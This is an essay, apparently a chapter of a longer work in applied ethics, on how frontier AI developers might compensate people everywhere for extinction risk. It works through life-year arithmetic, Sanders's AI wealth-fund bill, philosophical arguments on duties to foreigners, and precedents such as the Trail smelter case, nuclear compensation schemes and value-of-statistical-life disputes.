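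This helps the developers, who can treat AI as one part of modern technology. The girl in Azerbaijan benefits from vaccines, electricity and mobile phones, all of which carried risks for somebody. But almost any new danger would pass the test if developers could weigh it against all the good technology has done her. To be meaningful, the test must require that she be better off with frontier AI in the system than without it. The system must also be fair to her, and at present she can neither influence the risk nor impose a similar one on the developers.

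### Five months of life

Years of life make it possible to compare a cure with a risk of death without putting a price on either. Take a person with 40 expected years left. A 1% chance of dying soon costs that person 1% of 40 years, or 0.4 years. If AI then lengthens life for those who survive, the extra years *g* leave this person no worse off when:

0.99 × (40 + *g*) = 40

This gives *g* = 0.404 years, or just under five months. The table repeats the calculation for higher risks.

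| Risk of death from AI | Expected loss | Extra life needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 years | 4.8 months |
| 5% | 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 4.4 years |
| 25% | 10 years | 13.3 years |

Five extra months of life is a modest gain to expect from a technology that could transform medicine. According to the World Health Organization, global life expectancy rose by about six years between 2000 and 2019, or nearly four months a year. But much of that gain came from fewer young children dying, which doesn't lengthen the lives of people already in middle age. Giving adults thirteen extra years would require revolutionary medical advances.

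Bostrom and colleagues have such a revolution in mind. They think it plausible that, soon after superintelligence arrives, technology could free human lifespans from the limits of ageing. Even a small chance of so large a gain is worth a lot. A 0.4% chance of an extra 100 years is worth about five months of life, enough to offset a 1% risk of death. Whether the benefits offset the risk then depends almost entirely on a guess about whether anyone will cure ageing.

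Even a cure for ageing would justify only the risks that people have to take to get it. Suppose fast development carries a 5% risk of extinction, and waiting five years would cut this to 1%. Someone with a 2% chance of dying of something else during the wait, and so missing the cure, would still be safer waiting, because their total risk would be about 3%.

| Extra life from the cure | Expected years, fast development | Expected years, slow development |
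|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| 100 years | 133.0 | 136.6 |

The slow path is better in both cases, because hurrying adds four percentage points of risk to remove a two percent chance of missing out. Someone old or ill, with a much higher chance of dying during the wait, could reasonably prefer the fast path.

The life-years method leaves out several things that matter. It treats five extra months of life at age 85 as a fair exchange for a small chance of losing everything now, including the chance to raise one's children. Many people would refuse that trade. It counts extinction only as the person's own death, although extinction would also kill their family and everyone else who might have carried on their work. It counts no loss from a permanent dictatorship if its subjects live to a normal age. It also omits improvements in the years people would have lived anyway, which Bostrom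 and colleagues think could be large even if nobody lives any longer.

### Medical research

The OpenAI Foundation's health programme is the clearest attempt so far to turn AI wealth into longer lives. Taylor lists its goals as faster diagnosis, better treatments and cures. Longer life is the right kind of benefit by Goodin's standard. Research is also unusually easy to share, because once scientists know how to cure a disease, they can pass on the knowledge at almost no expense.

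The Foundation's open datasets don't pay for making or delivering the medicine. Production and delivery can fail the poorest countries badly, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines, which prevented few deaths there. A patient who can barely afford a patented drug may gain little overall from buying it. The Foundation could do more to repay people at risk if it required the companies that use its research to license cheap copies, and if it helped pay for clinics. The girl in Azerbaijan would then have a real chance of treatment if she fell ill. That chance has some value even if she stays healthy, just as the risk she bears is bad for her even if no catastrophe happens.

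Medical advances would have to save an enormous number of years of life to offset even a 1% risk of extinction. If people alive today have about 40 years left on average, that risk amounts to an expected loss of about 3.3 billion years of life. COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. If each of those people gained ten years, that comes to about 200 million years, so matching the expected loss would take about sixteen successes of that size. Everyone at risk would also need a fair chance of benefiting, and none of the successes could be advances that scientists would have made just as soon without dangerous AI.

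Some successes would fail this last test. Governments and drug companies already spend heavily on research, so a grant may bring a cure forward by a few years rather than create it. In that case, only the years gained should count. A grant can count as repayment even when the science has nothing to do with frontier AI, as long as the donor's money made the difference. If OpenAI's profits pay for a malaria vaccine that nobody else would have funded, the people it protects have received something from OpenAI.

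### Free and cheap AI

Most leading chatbots have a free version, and Dennis and colleagues note that they are available in most countries. They consider whether market forces alone will spread AI's benefits, which would make deliberate sharing unnecessary. Software is easier to distribute than machinery, and growing populations and incomes make poorer countries attractive markets. A free account requires only time and data from a user who already has a device and a connection.

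Free access reaches only some of the people at risk, and it would be worth too little to most of them. If an account is worth $200 a year to its user, it is worth $8,000 over 40 years, enough at Millbrook's price to offset a 0.4% risk of death. Some users gain far more, such as a programmer whose income doubles, but AI makes other users' skills worth less. A $200-a-year account would not make up for losing a $30,000 job, even before counting any risk of extinction.

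Many of these gains don't depend on dangerous systems. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most from affordable "small AI", designed for specific tasks and adapted to local languages, rather than from building frontier models. If so, the people with the least access to AI today could get much of what they need without anyone racing towards superintelligence. For example, a farmer who needs to identify a crop disease from a photograph gains little from a system that can also run a laboratory.

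Dennis and colleagues warn that spreading AI widely could also give more people systems with dangerous capabilities. A developer that released its most powerful model to everyone as repayment might help someone build the kind of weapon whose risk it was compensating people for. Dennis and colleagues consider digital infrastructure and applications for development goals much safer. A village that gets reliable electricity and internet can use whatever AI becomes available, and would benefit from both even if AI proved disappointing. But a company that pays for power lines is giving people something other than AI, and it should not count the ordinary spread of its product as further repayment.

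### Spending that lowers the risk

The OpenAI Foundation's other priority is AI resilience, or protecting society from AI's dangers. This spending can benefit everyone at risk without anyone having to find them, which no cure or chatbot comes close to doing. If it makes extinction less likely, the girl in Azerbaijan is immediately safer, whether or not she has electricity, a bank account or an honest government.

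But it isn't clear that reducing a danger you created repays anyone. Suppose the Millbrook owner fits a better valve, which halves the chance of an explosion, and the villagers now want $1,000 a year each instead of $2,000. If the owner then deducts another $1,000 each because the valve was worth that much to them, he owes nothing, although half the danger remains. He has counted the valve twice, because the smaller bill already reflects the lower risk and covers only the risk he still imposes.

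If he instead built a wall to protect Millbrook from a river that had always flooded, he would be reducing a danger he did not create. That would be a real benefit, and it would give Millbrook safety in return for the safety it had lost. Some resilience spending is like the wall. Better vaccines and air filters would protect people from natural pandemics as well as from viruses designed with AI, and stronger defences for hospitals would stop ordinary criminals too. A developer could fairly count the protection against dangers unrelated to AI as repayment. Research into keeping its own systems under control is like the valve, because it reduces a danger the developer created.

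Repayment is harder to work out when one company makes its rivals safer. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff joined the race because they thought nobody else would be as careful. Suppose a second owner builds a tank beside Millbrook to develop better valves, and the first owner copies them. The first tank's yearly risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, and the new tank adds another 1 in 4,000. This halves the villagers' yearly chance of dying to 1 in 2,000, and the second owner can reasonably claim credit for that. The two owners still jointly owe the villagers for the risk that remains. The second owner's safety work is a reason for the first to pay a larger share, but it does not reduce the total below what the remaining risk requires.

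Counting safety research as repayment assumes that it works as claimed. A company that wants to build a powerful system has a strong incentive to overestimate how much safer its research makes everyone else. The research can also encourage the company to take more risk, as when an owner fits a better valve to a tank and then fills the tank twice as full. Outsiders would need to measure the danger that remains, because they can learn very little about it from the amount a company spends on safety.

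People at risk may still prefer safety spending to cash. If the valve costs $200,000 a year and the reduction in danger is worth $1 million to the villagers, they gain more from the valve than from sharing the $200,000. The owner should buy every valve that costs less than the reduction in danger is worth to the villagers, and pay them for whatever danger is left.

Very small reductions in AI risk would justify spending large sums on safety. At Millbrook's price of $2 million per expected death, $25 billion of safety work would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 650,000, or by about 1 in 65,000 at a tenth of that price. Developers therefore have a strong reason to spend much more on safety before they pay anyone. If a 1% risk remained, they would still owe the girl in Azerbaijan for it.

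## Whether repayment may stop at a national border

A government that taxes AI companies, or takes shares in them, will want to spend the money on its own people, and most voters would expect it to. Governments already pay for pensions and schools at home that they would never provide abroad, and several well-known philosophers think this is right. But these philosophers were mostly asking how much help people owe to strangers, whereas the money owed to the girl in Azerbaijan is repayment of a debt.

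### The case for putting compatriots first

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, ties the demand for economic fairness to the state. A state makes people obey its rules on property, contracts and tax, and it claims to do this in their name. Citizens are therefore both subject to the system and, in a sense, responsible for it, so they can ask it to justify the inequalities it produces. No world state exists, so in Nagel's view the girl in Azerbaijan can't make that demand of Washington. He thinks everyone still owes her humanitarian concern, such as relief from starvation, and respect for her basic rights. According to *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* (Lowry 2008), Nagel calls this approach "political", as opposed to "cosmopolitan", and treats John Rawls as its leading example.

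Rawls's difference principle allows economic inequality only if it can be justified to the worst-off group in society. The principle seems to apply only within a single country, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*. Rawls wrote a separate book on relations between countries, *The Law of Peoples* (1999). In it he argues for limited state sovereignty, universal human rights and a duty of assistance, according to Bernstein's *Law of Peoples* (2011). The duty of assistance is owed to societies too poor or disordered to run decent institutions, and it ends once they can.

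Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, starts from the nation instead of the state. National communities are valuable to their members and make projects such as democracy and social justice possible. Mutual care helps hold these communities together, so Miller thinks some favouritism is justified. Lazar, in *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots*, reports that critics find the liberal idea of citizenship too thin to require anyone to favour fellow citizens over foreigners.

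If these philosophers are right, the United States may insure sick Americans before it pays for clinics in Azerbaijan. By the same reasoning, if AI profits are simply new wealth that Congress wants to share, Congress may keep most of that wealth in the country.

Miller lets a country give its own citizens' interests more weight only when it is giving aid. Its duties not to harm are strictly impartial, so it may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure large benefits for its own people. Nagel likewise treats rights against violence, enslavement and coercion as universal, whether or not people share a state. Rawls's position is less clear, because his principles for peoples include no rule on compensating foreigners for risk. But he does want peoples to correct any unjustified effects of the organisations through which they cooperate, which suggests that he would not have ignored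 the problem.

Even the view that rich countries owe poor foreigners almost no help could require large payments abroad. Rajczi, in *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice*, calls this the Minimalist View and takes up the philosopher Thomas Pogge's point that someone with no duty to help a stranger still has a duty not to harm her, and may owe her compensation for harm done.

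So a lot depends on whether exposing the girl to AI risk harms her or only fails to help her. If she catches measles and no American pays for her treatment, Americans haven't made her worse off, but a company in California that raises her chance of dying has. Harm of that kind falls under the impartial duties, which all but the most extreme nationalists accept.

### Foreigners may have the stronger claim

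Robert Goodin (1988) goes further, arguing in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that governments must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. He uses long-established law as a rough guide to people's settled moral views. Under such law, a government may conscript its own citizens, let a factory's fumes drift over its own towns, and dam a river that runs entirely through its own territory even though people downstream will suffer, but it may not do any of these things to people across the border.

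Goodin's most relevant example is a cap on compensation. Under American law at the time, the operators of a nuclear reactor would have to pay at most $560 million after an accident. Congress could impose that limit on Americans. But if the Fermi reactor near Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, he argues, international law would not have recognized the limit for damage to Canadians.

One explanation is that a country resembles a mutual-benefit society. Its members accept burdens because they share in the benefits, and outsiders, who get no benefits, should bear no burdens. Goodin thinks this explains the examples fairly well, but that it can't explain why countries support severely disabled citizens who will never pay in, or why they deny full benefits to foreign workers who do.

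He prefers to see borders as a way to divide up work. Everyone has duties to everyone, but the world runs better if each government looks after a particular population, just as a hospital runs better if each patient has a particular doctor. A doctor may spend the day on her own patients, but she may not harm another doctor's.

Both pictures count against limiting the dividend to Americans. The industry that endangers an American also pays taxes and employs workers in her country, and she can vote on how to regulate it. The girl in Azerbaijan faces the danger without those benefits or a vote. If her nationality affects her claim to compensation at all, it makes the claim stronger.

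Goodin's evidence is limited because states often ignore the rules he cites, and his examples mostly concern actual damage, such as fumes and floods, rather than a risk of damage. A strict duty not to harm foreigners might also require the developers to stop, in which case paying would not be enough. But if the developers continue, it is hard to see how a stricter duty towards foreigners could entitle them to less.

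### From humanity's knowledge to a dividend for Americans

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would put half the shares of the largest AI companies into a public fund. The argument for it rests on what all of humanity contributed, but the bill would pay only some people. In the opening findings, Sanders describes AI as a public resource whose value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. He accuses a few oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people, and concludes that the resulting wealth "must benefit humanity".

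Eleven pages later, the bill allocates the money to "direct payments to the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone in the United States. Nothing in the findings connects the two. According to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Sanders made the same argument on the Senate floor on 1 June.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders expects a payout that works out to $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 per American. Shared equally among everyone on Earth, it would come to $43 per person. Americans would then get $14.5 billion in total, and more than $335 billion a year would leave the country. That would be very hard to get through Congress, which probably explains the payout clause better than anything in the findings.

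The bill also cites Alaska, which has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth for decades, most recently $1,000 each in 2025. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute whom Leddy quotes, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. DeHaven opposes the whole bill, but his objection is most damaging to its treatment of foreigners. Alaska has no reason to pay Texans for its own oil, but an encyclopaedia article by a volunteer in Baku never belonged to the United States, and if using it to train an AI system creates a claim to the profits, the volunteer has a claim too. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* welcomes Sanders's proposal but also argues that its logic "applies globally".

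Sanders could reply that Congress can tax only companies within its reach, and that other countries are free to set up their own funds. But the limit on whom Congress can tax doesn't explain where the bill spends the money, since Congress can send money abroad. The freedom to set up a fund is also little use to most countries, which, like Azerbaijan, have no frontier developer to tax.

He could instead drop the argument about humanity and defend the dividend as Nagel might, as a way for citizens to share wealth produced under laws they all must obey. That would be a good reason to pay Americans, but it would justify the dividend only as benefit sharing, and people would still be owed compensation for the risk.

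### What the home country puts in

Americans can also argue that they paid for much of AI's development. Sanders makes this argument too, saying AI rests on decades of publicly funded research, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. Taxpayers also built the universities that trained the researchers, and they pay for the courts that enforce the companies' contracts. American investors supplied much of the capital and could have lost it. Towns near the data centres put up with the noise and the demand for electricity. The girl in Azerbaijan did none of this, so giving her the same share seems unfair.

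Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that larger contributors may deserve more of the benefits, and reject only a claim to keep all of them. On that view, a larger dividend for Americans could be fair, but only if people in other countries also received one.

The argument is weaker against a claim for compensation, because contributors earn a share of the profit, which is what remains after debts are paid. Suppose a town called Eastford lent money to the Millbrook factory and built the road to its gates. Eastford deserves a good return, but if the factory makes $10 million a year and owes Millbrook $2 million for the danger, Eastford and the owner have $8 million to divide. Millbrook is still owed its $2 million even though it didn't help build the road.

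If the Sanders fund made payments in the same order, it could favour Americans while still paying everyone else. In the table, part of the $350 billion goes in equal shares to everyone in the world, including Americans, as compensation. Americans then divide the rest among themselves as a return on what they put in.

| Part of the $350 billion shared worldwide | Each American receives | Each person elsewhere receives |
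|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,030 | $0 |
| $100 billion | $750 | $12 |
| $175 billion | $540 | $21 |
| All of it | $43 | $43 |

In the second row, Americans keep nearly three-quarters of their dividend. Whether $12 would be enough for anyone else depends on the size of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is an average risk of death of at least 1 in 4,800 per year. At Millbrook's price of $2 million per expected death, each person would be owed about $420 a year, or $3.4 trillion a year worldwide. If progress is slow, the chance is 1% and the total is about $680 billion a year.

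The fund couldn't pay either bill, so nothing would be left for Americans even if they had a strong claim to whatever remained after compensation. But Millbrook's price is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At a tenth of that price, compensation would take $340 billion of the $350 billion if progress is rapid, but only $68 billion if it is slow.

Other countries also contribute. A company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use, with machines from the Netherlands, and many of the developers' researchers grew up and went to school abroad. If contributions justify extra payments, some of that money has to go abroad. A defender of the American dividend could say that Taiwanese and Dutch companies have already been paid for their products, but American landlords, lenders and electricity suppliers have also been paid for what they provide.

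### The international rules on harm across borders

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. Canada paid the United States $350,000, and an arbitration tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter, so the US government would struggle to argue that AI risk is purely a matter for the companies.

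The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, turned this idea into more general rules. Under its 2001 articles on prevention, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other countries from hazardous activities, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and many experts would describe frontier AI that way.

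In 2006 the commission added principles on who should bear the loss if harm occurs anyway. Under these principles, the state where the activity takes place should make sure that foreign victims get prompt and adequate compensation. The operator should have to pay even if no one proves it was at fault, and should carry insurance or another financial guarantee. If that money runs out, the state should make sure more is available. Foreign victims should also have access to remedies at least as good as those for domestic victims.

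On paper this is close to what the girl in Azerbaijan needs. But the principles are not binding, and they provide compensation only after damage has happened. It is also unclear whether they apply to AI. The 2001 articles cover harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A toxic cloud clearly qualifies. A virus that a terrorist designs with the help of an American chatbot also has physical consequences, but the developer could argue that the terrorist's activity caused the harm, not its own.

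The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a binding treaty in force since 2015, requires the country where an accident happens to make about $400 million available first. If the damage is greater, the other member countries contribute to a second fund. Ordinarily, half of that fund can go to victims in any member country, and the other half is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Without the reserved half, claims from near the reactor could use up all the money before anyone abroad was paid.

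The second fund does not pay for damage in countries that haven't joined, however much fallout lands there. This limit is a sensible way to persuade countries to join and pay their contributions. But a fund with this limit would fail to compensate everyone put at risk, because people are no safer when their government declines to sign a treaty.

### Two groups exposed to the same country's bombs

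The United States has compensated people inside and outside its borders for nuclear testing, but has treated the two groups very differently. Between 1946 and 1958 it exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls then under its administration. The combined power of these explosions was roughly a hundred times that of all the above-ground tests in Nevada. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, as the islands became self-governing, the United States put $150 million into a fund to settle all past, present and future claims.

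The agreement also set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which had no power to make the United States add to the fund. The tribunal awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for the loss of land and the cost of cleaning it up. It could pay less than $4 million, or under 0.2%, of the property awards. It paid most of the roughly $96 million in awards for illness before the money ran out. Many people died before being paid in full. In 2000, the islands' government asked Congress for more money under a clause that allowed for changed circumstances. The US administration rejected its case, and American courts dismissed the islanders' lawsuits.

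The US government says it has spent more than $600 million on the consequences of the tests, including health care and resettlement. It can also point out that the islands' leaders signed the agreement. But they were negotiating for independence from the United States at the time, so they could hardly refuse.

The settlement treated four atolls as the affected area and gave each its own share of the fund. Fallout also reached other islands, but their people received no such share. The tribunal was more generous, letting anyone who had been in the country during the tests claim for a listed illness without proving that radiation caused it.

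The tribunal borrowed that approach partly from the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which Congress passed in 1990 for people in the United States. The act paid $50,000 to "downwinders", people who had lived in certain counties of Nevada, Utah and Arizona during the tests and later developed one of a list of diseases, mainly cancers. Workers at the test sites could get $75,000 and uranium miners $100,000. By the time the act lapsed in 2024, the government had paid over $2.6 billion on about 41,000 claims.

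The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act originally left out the people of New Mexico who had lived near the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. In July 2025 Congress revived the act, raised payments for downwinders to $100,000, and extended the eligible area to all of New Mexico, Utah and Idaho. It also added communities in Missouri, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alaska that had lived with waste from the nuclear weapons programme. Colorado, Montana and Guam are still excluded, although a bill that the Senate passed in 2024 would have covered them. People cannot claim for having lived in Canada or Mexico, although fallout from the 1945 test reached both countries.

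The new sums and the new map came after years of pressure from senators whose constituents were ill. The Marshall Islands, which have no senators in Congress, brought it claims about the same kind of harm from larger bombs, and Congress did not change their settlement. Foreigners' lack of a vote therefore costs them money as well as influence, and a repayment scheme for AI that any one country's parliament could rewrite would probably favor that country's voters in the same way.

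Neither scheme pays for exposure alone. A downwinder who stayed healthy gets nothing from the act, even after years of worry. But both show that a government can pay for a risk without working out whom it harmed, using only a person's address, dates and diagnosis. The risk of extinction hardly depends on address, so the eligible area would include everyone on Earth.

### Paying governments or paying people

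Goodin explains that under traditional international law, someone wronged by a foreign state usually can't protest to it directly and has to ask her own government to do it. He thinks this arrangement is justified only if everybody has a competent protector. People whose government is unwilling or unable to protect them become the responsibility of all states together. At the very least, other states would be wrong to press their own citizens' claims hard against people who have no one to speak for them.

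The Marshall Islands settlement shows that when claims are left to a government, it can sign away what its people are owed. It can also keep the money. At $43 a head, Azerbaijan's 10 million people would be due about $440 million a year. Their government has a large income from oil and gas, which it saves or spends through the state budget instead of paying it out as a dividend. If the compensation went the same way, the girl might get a better road or school, or she might get nothing, and she could do little about it. In the worst countries, officials might pocket the money, as the mayor did with Millbrook's $2 million.

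Paying governments can also easily distort the amount paid per person. An equal split of $350 billion among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each government $1.8 billion, which is about $180,000 per person in Tuvalu and $1.24 per person in India. Any payment to governments has to depend on the number of people they represent.

There are still good reasons to send the money through governments. A few dollars per person may achieve little, while $440 million could pay for vaccines or stronger hospitals that protect everyone in the country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow benefits to arrive through states or other intermediaries, provided that each individual can actually enjoy them. A hospital within reach of the village might meet that condition, but spending on the presidential palace would not.

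The United Nations Compensation Commission found a workable middle course after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. It paid about $52 billion, mostly from Iraq's oil revenue, on some 1.5 million successful claims. People forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait could get a fixed sum, such as $2,500, with little paperwork. The money went through governments but was meant for named people. Governments could keep only a small percentage for their costs, and had to report on the payments and return any money they did not distribute. United Nations agencies filed claims for Palestinians and others who had no government to file for them.

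A scheme for AI risk would have about 5,000 times as many recipients. It would have to verify that each person exists and has not already been paid, but it would not have to examine what happened to them. That is still a large task, since hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity.

Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a "global dividend" paid directly to individuals, because AI draws on shared human knowledge and may destroy jobs everywhere. The dividend isn't meant to compensate people for the danger, but a scheme that did so would work in much the same way. She prefers payments that people are entitled to. Alaska can cut its dividend when the state budget is tight, whereas tribal law protects the payments that members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians receive from casino revenue.

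Direct payment has its own risks. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and didn't understand what the vouchers were worth, Yelizarova writes, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became immensely rich. Czechoslovakia ran a similar scheme with a campaign to explain it, and did better. If developers paid the world in shares, much the same could happen in any poor village where a buyer offered cash. Cash, or shares that people can't sell for some years, would be safer. A government can also take back a direct payment by taxing it or cutting other benefits, though people would at least see what it had taken.

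The Marshall Islands now offer a more hopeful example. According to Equal Right, they recently became the first country to legislate a national basic income paid from a sovereign wealth fund. Much of the fund's money came from the United States. Each resident can receive about $200 a quarter, wherever in the islands they live. The payments are too small and came too late to replace what the tribunal awarded, but they show that a government can take money from abroad and share it equally among its people.

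The recipient requirement favours paying people by default. Governments that agree to outside checks could deliver the money. Where a government would probably keep it, an independent trustee could hold each person's share until it can be paid. The money should go to public projects instead only if there is real evidence that the people concerned want that, and those who don't would still have a claim.

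### When several countries host developers

Chinese and American companies endanger the girl in Azerbaijan, and others may soon do so. No one can say whose system would cause a catastrophe, so no one can divide repayment according to fault.

The nuclear convention has a formula for a similar problem. Members contribute to the second fund mostly according to their reactor capacity, with about a tenth of the total divided according to what they pay the United Nations. For AI, the closest equivalent to reactor capacity is probably the computing power that a country's companies use to train and run advanced systems. Computing power is measurable and grows with the scale of the activity, but it doesn't reflect how careful each company is, and a country with lax rules should pay more. Profits are a worse measure, because a company can endanger the world for years while making a loss.

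Suppose the yearly bill is $100 billion, or about $12.20 per person, and American companies have 75% of the computing power, Chinese companies 15%, and companies in other countries 10%. The United States would pay $9.15 of each person's payment, China $1.83, and the other countries together $1.22. The formula should assign computing power to the owner's country, because American companies also build data centres in the Gulf and could otherwise shift their share of the bill to a country outside the scheme.

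People in the United States and China should be paid like everyone else, even though each country's companies endanger the other's population. The two countries should not cancel out what they owe each other, the way Fletcher's two pilots do, because the people in danger are not the ones creating the danger. A farmer in Sichuan, for example, has done nothing to put a nurse in Ohio at risk.

A common fund would be better than separate payments from each host country. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing AI's benefits is becoming a soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, with other countries under pressure to choose between them. They add that earlier promises to share benefits have a poor record. Countries that supply genetic material for medical research, for instance, usually fail to get the benefits of that research. If each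 power paid its own allies, some people would be paid twice and others not at all. With a common fund, the amount a person gets would not depend on which side her government had taken.

China might well refuse to contribute. If the two countries owe the money jointly, as the two owners of tanks beside Millbrook do, the girl could ask the United States for the whole $12.20, and the United States could then try to recover China's share from Beijing. She is owed the whole amount, but Congress would be very unlikely to agree to pay it. If the United States paid only its own share, she would get $9.15, three-quarters of what she is owed. If it refused to pay until China did, she would get nothing, while companies in both countries continued to endanger her.

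## Whether poorer people should receive more

A payment of $43 a year to everyone on Earth would give a nurse in Ohio who earns $85,000 a year the same sum as a farm labourer who earns $1,000. If the payment is compensation for the risk of extinction, it makes up for a burden they share, because extinction would kill them both. Similarly, a driver who dents two identical cars owes each owner the same repair, even if one is a millionaire. Many people would still call equal payments unfair because the nurse would barely notice the money, but it isn't obvious why the labourer's poverty should affect what AI developers owe.

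### Why courts ignore need

Goodin discusses the apparent opposition between compensation and redistribution in a chapter of *Compensatory Justice* (1991), edited by Chapman. Compensation returns people to their previous position, while redistribution tries to move them to a different one. Courts and insurance schemes almost entirely ignore need. Accident victims who give their damages to charity have as much right to the money as those who spend it on food, and a thief can't defend himself by saying he stole only from the rich. Schemes that replace lost wages even pay high earners more, although high earners usually have more savings.

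Goodin explains this practice by arguing that people plan their lives around what they can reasonably expect to keep. Compensation lets them carry on after an unexpected blow, provided it is full, prompt and certain. In his view, the practice can't depend on the earlier distribution of wealth being fair, because courts never ask whether it was. If he sprayed graffiti on Standard Oil's pumps, he would have to pay for the cleaning no matter how Rockefeller built the company. Nor can its purpose be to right wrongs, because no-fault schemes pay people when nobody did anything wrong.

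On this view, a government can compensate rich people for their losses and still tax them heavily, as long as it announces the tax early enough for them to plan around it. But it shouldn't redistribute by leaving their losses uncompensated. Goodin calls it "plainly crazy" to treat a fire in a rich person's house as a substitute for taxation, since that would take money only from those rich people who happened to have a fire.

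Replying in the same volume, Elizabeth Anderson and Saul Levmore find this account too simple, but both keep compensation and redistribution apart. Anderson argues that compensation also meets basic needs and promotes autonomy. Levmore stresses that making people pay for harm discourages them from causing it, and that this works only if the law redistributes by other means.

For AI risk, this suggests paying the nurse and the labourer by the same standard and then taxing the nurse to help the labourer. Unfortunately, only the first step is possible worldwide. The United States can tax the nurse, but it will spend most of the money at home. Goodin assumes a state that does both, and without one, nothing makes up for a payment rule that ignores need.

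He also suggests, more tentatively, that need might matter to compensation itself. People who don't know where they will eat or sleep tonight can hardly make plans, so anyone who values planning has a reason to help them. But he thinks wrecking plans that people are already carrying out is worse than leaving people unable to make them, and an AI catastrophe would wreck the plans of both the nurse and the labourer.

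### What a 1% risk is worth

To calculate how much each person is owed, we need a price for risk. Economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, not the amount any one person would pay to avoid certain death.

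The US health department's central value of a statistical life for 2026 is $14.1 million, within a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives almost the same figure, $14.2 million for 2025. Both are about seven times what the villagers of Millbrook asked for. At $14.1 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $141,000 to a typical American.

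Poorer people pay less for safety because they have less to spend. The health department assumes that the value of safety rises in proportion to income. Suppose this also holds between countries, and that the family of the girl in Azerbaijan has $4,250 a year per person, a twentieth of the nurse's income. Avoiding a 1% risk is then worth $7,050 to her.

This doesn't mean her life matters less to her. Bressler and Heal (2022) explain in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* that, on standard assumptions, people who put very different dollar values on the same risk can be giving up equal amounts of welfare. Parting with $7,050 would hurt the girl's family about as much as parting with $141,000 would hurt the nurse.

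Full compensation can mean paying poorer people less. If $7,050 is enough to leave the girl no worse off and the nurse needs $141,000, the nurse would receive twenty times as much.

This reasoning has a weakness, because the value of a statistical life mostly measures what people will pay for safety, which depends on what they can afford. The girl's family could never pay $141,000 to protect her from a danger, but they might well refuse to let a stranger endanger her for less than that. People often demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, and the difference could be especially large for a risk as high as 1%. The nurse's $141,000 may also be too low, but her income limits that figure less.

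### The 1995 row over unequal lives

In 1995 governments refused to accept economists' estimates of the cost of global warming, which valued people's lives according to income. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. The Independent reported that most of the deaths would be in developing countries, so the low values made global warming look much cheaper.

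That mattered because the estimated damage was close to the estimated cost of preventing it. The campaigner Aubrey Meyer pointed out that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. A government could read this as advice to do very little. Meyer also noticed that when the economists valued lives in poor countries, they assumed those countries would stay poor, although other work for the panel assumed they would grow richer.

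India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed the summary and asked for one value for everybody, preferably the higher one. David Pearce, an economist who helped write the chapter, refused to revise it. He allowed that a common value might be legitimate, but said the panel hadn't asked for one and that averaging the values would barely change the conclusions. Yet Times Higher Education reported that, according to the revised summary, valuing all lives equally would have led to the opposite conclusion. Both could be true, since valuing every life at the rich countries' level would raise the total far more than averaging would.

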